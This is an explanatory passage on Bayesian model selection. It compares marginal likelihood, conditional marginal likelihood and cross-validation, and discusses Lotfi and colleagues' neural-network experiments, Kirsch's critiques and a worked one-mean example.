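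One of their examples is finding the true number of dimensions in noisy data that lie near a flat surface. Maximum likelihood always chooses the largest number available. They describe cross-validation as cumbersome and often inaccurate for this task, while the marginal likelihood converges to the true number as the data accumulate. The marginal likelihood can also be used to detect symmetries, such as the fact that rotating an image doesn't change what it shows.

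However, the marginal likelihood isn't always the better choice in small samples. In Gaussian process regressions on 100 simulated datasets, Lotfi and colleagues found that maximising it made the curves too smooth, especially with fewer than 20 observations. Maximising the conditional marginal likelihood oversmoothed less. The prior affects forecasts more when the sample is small, so a good prior helps the marginal likelihood select models that forecast well, and a bad prior does more damage.

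Cross-validation also works less well with little data. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) examines how small samples, misspecified models and models with very similar forecasts can make the usual margin of error for a leave-one-out comparison unreliable. With 20 or 30 observations, an analyst has good reason to use BMA if the priors can include real knowledge. Without such knowledge, equal weights are probably safer than BMA or cross-validation.

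### Tests on neural networks

Immer and colleagues had proposed choosing the neural network with the higher marginal likelihood. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues tested whether the marginal likelihood could identify the most accurate of 25 image-classification networks. The networks were convolutional or residual, varied in depth and width, and were used to classify small photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

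On CIFAR-100, the correlation between networks' marginal likelihoods and their accuracy depended on the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior on the network's parameters. With a precision of 100, networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, though the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

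Lowering the prior's precision from 100 to 0.001 multiplies its standard deviation by 316 and subtracts about 5.8 from the log marginal likelihood for every parameter that the data determine well. This penalises large networks most, so if they are also more accurate, the ranking reverses.

Tuning the precision to maximise the marginal likelihood made the correlation positive again. A separate precision for each layer worked better than one for the whole network. With one shared precision, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks and became positive only when Lotfi and colleagues included the residual networks. They found no general rule for how many settings an analyst must tune to get a positive correlation.

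Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, so their test doesn't show how exact marginal likelihoods would have behaved. The approximation measures only one peak of the posterior, but a neural network's posterior has many. In a simple example with a repeating posterior, they showed that widening the prior steadily lowered the approximation but left the true marginal likelihood about the same. Part of the negative correlation may therefore come from the approximation.

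The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low precisions. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their predicted probabilities improved the correlation.

Kirsch (2023) argues in *Bayesian Model Selection* that this remedy can fail too. The paper distinguishes two reasons for poor forecasts. A prior that conflicts with the data hurts a model early on, while a false model keeps forecasting badly however much data it has. If the model closer to the truth has the worse prior, it forecasts worse at first but better later. The conditional marginal likelihood averages over a range of training sizes, so it can still favour the model that will forecast worse from now on.

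The problem can arise even with one unknown mean. Suppose the true mean is 0.1 and there are 150 observations with a variance of 1. Model 0 fixes the mean at 0 and has an expected loss of 0.0050 on the next observation. Model 1 estimates the mean with a flat prior and has an expected loss of 0.0033. If the analyst trains on the first 50 observations and scores the other 100, the expected total losses are 0.50 for model 0 and 0.55 for model 1, which wrongly favours model 0. Training on the first 100 gives 0.25 and 0.20, which correctly favours model 1, but a real analyst wouldn't know where to split the data.

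Kirsch notes that these differences disappear with enough data, but that this can take a lot of data. Kirsch's 2024 post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, extends the criticism to the neural-network experiments and questions how useful the conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning.
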